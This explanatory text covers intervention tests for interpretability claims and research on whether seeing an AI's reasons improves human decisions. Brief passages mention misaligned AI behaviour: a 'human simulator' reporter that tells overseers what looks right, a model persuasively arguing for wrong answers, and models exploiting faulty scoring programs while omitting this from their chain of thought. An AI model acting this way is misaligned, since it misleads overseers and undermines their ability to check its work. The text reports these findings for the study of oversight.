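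Suppose a program adds the numbers from 1 to 4 and gets 10. It might add them one at a time, with running totals of 1, 3, 6 and 10, or it might use the formula 4 × 5 / 2. Both explanations predict the right output for any list of this kind, so more examples won't show which is correct, but changing an intermediate value will. If the program adds one number at a time, raising the running total from 3 to 4 should make the answer 11, whereas a program that uses the formula has no running total to change.

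A claim about a model's internals should count as evidence once it has correctly predicted the result of such an intervention, or of a separate method that doesn't share its likely errors. Until then, it is a hypothesis to test. The bracket circuit in the weight-sparse model met this standard because it predicted which lists the full model would close wrongly. For the edited rabbit couplet, the prediction held about half the time. Agreement between two NLAs would be weaker evidence if both had started from Claude's guesses, because they could share the same errors.

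The same test could, in principle, distinguish the two reporters in the vault example. A researcher would change the predictor's representation of where the diamond is while keeping the actions and the predicted video the same. A direct translator's answer should change, but a human simulator's should not, because that answer depends only on the video and the actions. But the researcher must first find where the predictor represents the diamond, without relying on the reporter.

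## Whether people decide better when they can see the machine's reasons

An accurate explanation can still be useless to the person who reads it. To find out whether readable reasons are worth providing, researchers give people decisions to make, show the machine's reasons to only some of them, and compare the results. On average, seeing the reasons has improved people's decisions very little.

### How the experiments work

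A typical experiment compares four conditions. Here is an invented set of results:

| Condition | Correct |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 65% |
| AI alone | 80% |
| Person who sees the AI's answer | 76% |
| Person who sees the AI's answer and an explanation | 77% |

Seeing the AI's answer helps people a lot, and seeing its explanation too adds one percentage point. But the person and the AI together still do worse than the AI alone, so there is no *human–AI synergy*, which requires the team to do better than either the person or the AI alone.

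Experiments measure performance in different units, such as percentages or dollars. To combine them, researchers convert each difference into an *effect size*, usually Hedges' g:

g = J × (average score in one condition − average score in the other) / s,

where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary within a condition, and J is a correction for small samples that is slightly below 1. If s is 10 percentage points, the explanation in the table has an effect of about 0.1. A randomly chosen person with the explanation would then beat a randomly chosen person without it about 53% of the time. At g = 0.5, which researchers usually call a medium effect, this would be 64%.

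People can score 80% by blindly following an AI that is right 80% of the time, so a higher score doesn't always mean better judgement. Researchers therefore also measure how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice, which is called *over-reliance*. An explanation that improves judgement should widen the gap between these two rates, while one that merely persuades raises both.

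*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects that judging people by this definition means judging them by luck. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60%, the person should follow the AI, even in the rare case where it turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld would rather judge people by whether they rely on whichever is more likely to be right, the AI or themselves.

### Apartment prices with the formula in view

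*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), an early cautionary study, reported four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a model that computed a weighted sum of either two facts (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. For ordinary apartments, the predictions were the same in every version.

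In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box. Following the model more closely would have improved their estimates, because it was more accurate than they were.

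The model also made some large mistakes. It added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. The same thing happened when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues scaled the prices down to match the rest of the country.

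The effect didn't appear in the third experiment, in which people estimated every price before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, but not among participants who saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. The researchers think that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. In the first two experiments, people who could predict the model well had also just written down its inflated price, which may have influenced their own estimate. That can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared in the fourth experiment, which didn't ask people to guess the model's price.

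In these experiments, whether visible weights made people worse at catching errors depended on what else people saw, and when. The experiments tested only one kind of model, and none of the participants were experts.

### Teams against their better member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07).

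Results varied widely around the average. Teams did better than either people or the AI alone when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments with the same design for each task, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. For identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

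A team shows synergy only if it scores higher than both the person and the AI alone, so averaging their two scores could never produce it. In nearly all the experiments, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the result depended partly on how well they judged when to follow it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. If so, synergy will become rarer as AI overtakes people at more tasks, unless something else helps people recognise its mistakes.

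The type of task also made a statistically significant difference. When teams chose between fixed options, they did worse than their better member alone (g = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19), but it rests on only 34 effect sizes and its confidence interval includes zero. A writer can leave routine passages to the AI and work on the rest, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance.

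Synergy did not differ significantly between experiments in which the AI gave explanations and those in which it did not. This comparison is indirect, since the two groups of experiments may also differ in many other ways.

### What the explanation adds

A more direct test compares people given the AI's answer and an explanation to people in the same experiment given only the answer. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined such comparisons from 27 articles, covering about 7,700 participants. All the tasks involved classification, such as deciding whether a review is fake.

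People decided better with the AI's answer and an explanation than with no help, a medium effect (g = 0.52). The explanation added only 0.09 to the effect of seeing the answer alone, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 0.09 is about one percentage point.

Even this average may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning how easily flaws such as excluding participants after assigning them to groups could have distorted its results. The effect was 0.05 in studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07, and its interval included zero.

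The kind of explanation made no significant difference either. The effect was 0.11 for explanations that showed how much each fact counted, 0.07 for similar examples, and −0.02 for *counterfactuals*, which describe a change that would alter the answer, such as "with $5,000 more income, the bank would have approved the loan". Haag suggests that how well an explanation fits the task matters more than its type, as cognitive fit theory would predict.

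Haag's figures exclude experiments in which people had to predict the model's output, a task that visible weights made easier in the apartment study. They also exclude experiments that showed explanations only after a task, to help people learn for the next one.

### Learning from the outcome

People who never find out which answers were right have little chance to learn when an AI's reasons suggest that its answer is wrong. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) checked which experiments in the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis gave participants *outcome feedback*, meaning the correct answer after each case. The typical study had a single session with about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback.

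| Experiments | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| With explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Human-AI teams with explanations but no feedback clearly did worse than the better of the two working alone. Teams with both explanations and feedback may have done better, but the interval for the difference includes zero. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations produce synergy only when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is.

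Their explanation is plausible. Someone who repeatedly sees the apartment model overprice homes with many bathrooms could learn to distrust it whenever bathrooms account for much of the price. But only 10 of the 74 papers had any feedback, and none varied feedback within an experiment, so the studies with feedback may also have had easier tasks or more motivated participants. The direction of the pattern didn't change when Berger and colleagues accounted for each factor in the original analysis, such as the type of task, but unrecorded differences could still explain it.

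In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) did vary feedback. Participants answered difficult two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. For some participants, the model argued for the right answer in every conversation before the last, and for others it always argued for the wrong one.

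With feedback, people followed the helpful model, which was always right, 67% of the time and the unhelpful one, which was always wrong, 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, so five minutes of argument on each question was not enough for them to tell the two apart.

Feedback matters, but this result doesn't show that it helped people use the model's reasons. Jones and colleagues also tested bare hints, which were answers without any argument. A good record increased people's reliance on hints about as much as on conversations, so people may have learned only how far to trust the source. The record was all they needed in this experiment, because the model had usually been either right every time or wrong every time. Reasons would matter more with an AI that is right in some cases and wrong in others, because people would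 have to learn to tell those cases apart.

In many real decisions, people learn the outcome late or not at all. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

### Reasons written by language models

Most of the experiments in these reviews are older than today's language models, which can give reasons in fluent sentences. Newer studies suggest that fluent reasons persuade people, but their results differ on how much such reasons improve judgement.

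In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that used photos and technical specifications. Written explanations improved people's decisions, but only by making them follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Since the AI was right 75% of the time, following it more was enough to raise their scores.

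Some participants also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photos and from the specifications. When the two conclusions agreed, people followed the AI more, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more likely to be right when they agreed. When the conclusions disagreed, seeing them had no effect on decisions.

If an AI is wrong half the time, following it more brings no benefit. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used this arrangement with science and maths problems from an Indian entrance exam, which were too hard for most of the participants to solve. Each of five groups had 25 people, who judged eight answers apiece:

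| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides improve judgement, but their figures are more favourable to chains of thought. Reading one increased people's acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points without increasing their acceptance of wrong ones. People who read the chain of thought judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same share as those who read both sides, compared with 53.8% for those who saw only the answer. But with about 200 judgements per group, a difference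 of 7 points could easily be due to chance. The study is better evidence that one-sided arguments are risky than that any format improves judgement.

People were also poor judges of what helped them. They rated the one-sided argument the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model wrote that argument after the AI had answered.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied which errors readers notice. Each of 800 people read one chain of thought about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short story was morally acceptable, and said whether the reasoning contained an error. They reported an error in 69% of the texts with a planted contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 16% of the texts where none had been planted. People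 were less likely to report errors if they agreed with the verdict or if they read a version in a confident tone.

A chain of thought can therefore help people catch errors in the written reasoning, but it helps much less with what the model left out. This is a problem for oversight, because when a model relies on a hint or exploits a faulty scoring program, its chain of thought often omits that fact.

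### Radiologists and GPT-4

Experts might use reasons better, since they know enough to judge them. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Those who received a step-by-step explanation from GPT-4 were correct 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who received a diagnosis without detailed reasons.

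The advice differed in accuracy as well as format, so this may not be a true exception to the pattern. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. Step-by-step explanations still performed better when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this difference, but the advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which every format was right or every format was wrong.

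Spitzer and colleagues think the steps helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes. But when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with the steps and 30.6% without them. With the steps, radiologists' rate of following correct diagnoses rose most when the explanation was wrong, which is hard to attribute to careful checking. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists in all the comparisons, so this experiment found no synergy either.

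Radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses followed GPT-4's first choice in 80% of the cases where both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong. Arguments for and against an answer may help people doubt it, but a list of alternatives doesn't necessarily do so.

Expertise still seems to offer some protection against wrong suggestions. *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports on a chest imaging study in which good explanations made readers more likely to accept correct suggestions but could also lead them to accept wrong ones. More expert readers accepted fewer of the wrong ones.

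### Explanations that let a person check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only when they let a person verify the answer. In their maze example, if an AI's answer is only that there is a way out, a person must trust it or solve the maze themselves. If the AI also draws the path, the person can check whether the path crosses a wall. A factorisation or a Lean proof is useful for the same reason.

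Such explanations can make even a poor AI useful. Suppose a person classifies 80% of images correctly and an AI only 10%, but the person can always tell when the AI is right. If the person accepts those answers and does the rest alone, the team should get

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82,

or 82%, assuming the AI's successes are no more common on images that the person finds easy. With an AI that is right 80% of the time and a person who is right 60% of the time, the same calculation gives 92%.

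A weight or a highlighted word rarely lets people check whether the AI's answer is right. The apartment model's formula lets them check its arithmetic, but not what a buyer will pay. An explanation also doesn't help just because it is faithful to the model. By Fok and Weld's account, a path out of a maze would help just as much if the AI had drawn it after reaching its answer by some other method.

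They tested the idea by sorting 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. They judged that it did in five, and in all five, the person and the AI did better together than either did alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

The division is striking, but Fok and Weld made it themselves, using results that were already public. They counted written reasons for answers to logic questions as impossible to verify, but those for some other multiple-choice questions as verifiable. A stricter test would first have people rate how easily an explanation lets them check an answer, then measure how well the person and machine do together.

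The newer experiments mostly fit the idea that seeing a machine's reasons helps people when they can check them. Readers caught a far larger share of the contradictions in a text than of the missing steps, which are harder to check for. In the conversations about physics and probability, most people couldn't check the arguments and were often misled. The exam problems are a less clear case, because the chain of thought may have helped people who couldn't solve the problems themselves. They may have been able to check some steps that they couldn't have found on their own.

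An explanation can also let people check only part of an answer. If the AI's path goes through a wall, people can see that the path is wrong, but this doesn't show that the maze has no way out. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, drawing the path to one of them does little to show whether the AI chose correctly. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest path to all three would help, because people could then compare them. This suggests designing explanations around what a person needs to check rather than how the model works.

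Feedback may also help by teaching people to recognise the kinds of cases in which a model fails. A person who has learned that the apartment model overvalues bathrooms still can't verify a price, but knows when to be suspicious. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people build up such knowledge over time, but most of the experiments were too short to measure this.

People who build or audit a model can also use its reasons without judging individual cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the visible weights to design the apartments that misled their participants, after noticing how much an extra bathroom raised the model's predicted price. They say such errors would have been harder to find in a black box. A developer who noticed the same weight could correct the model once, so later users would not have to catch the mistake.
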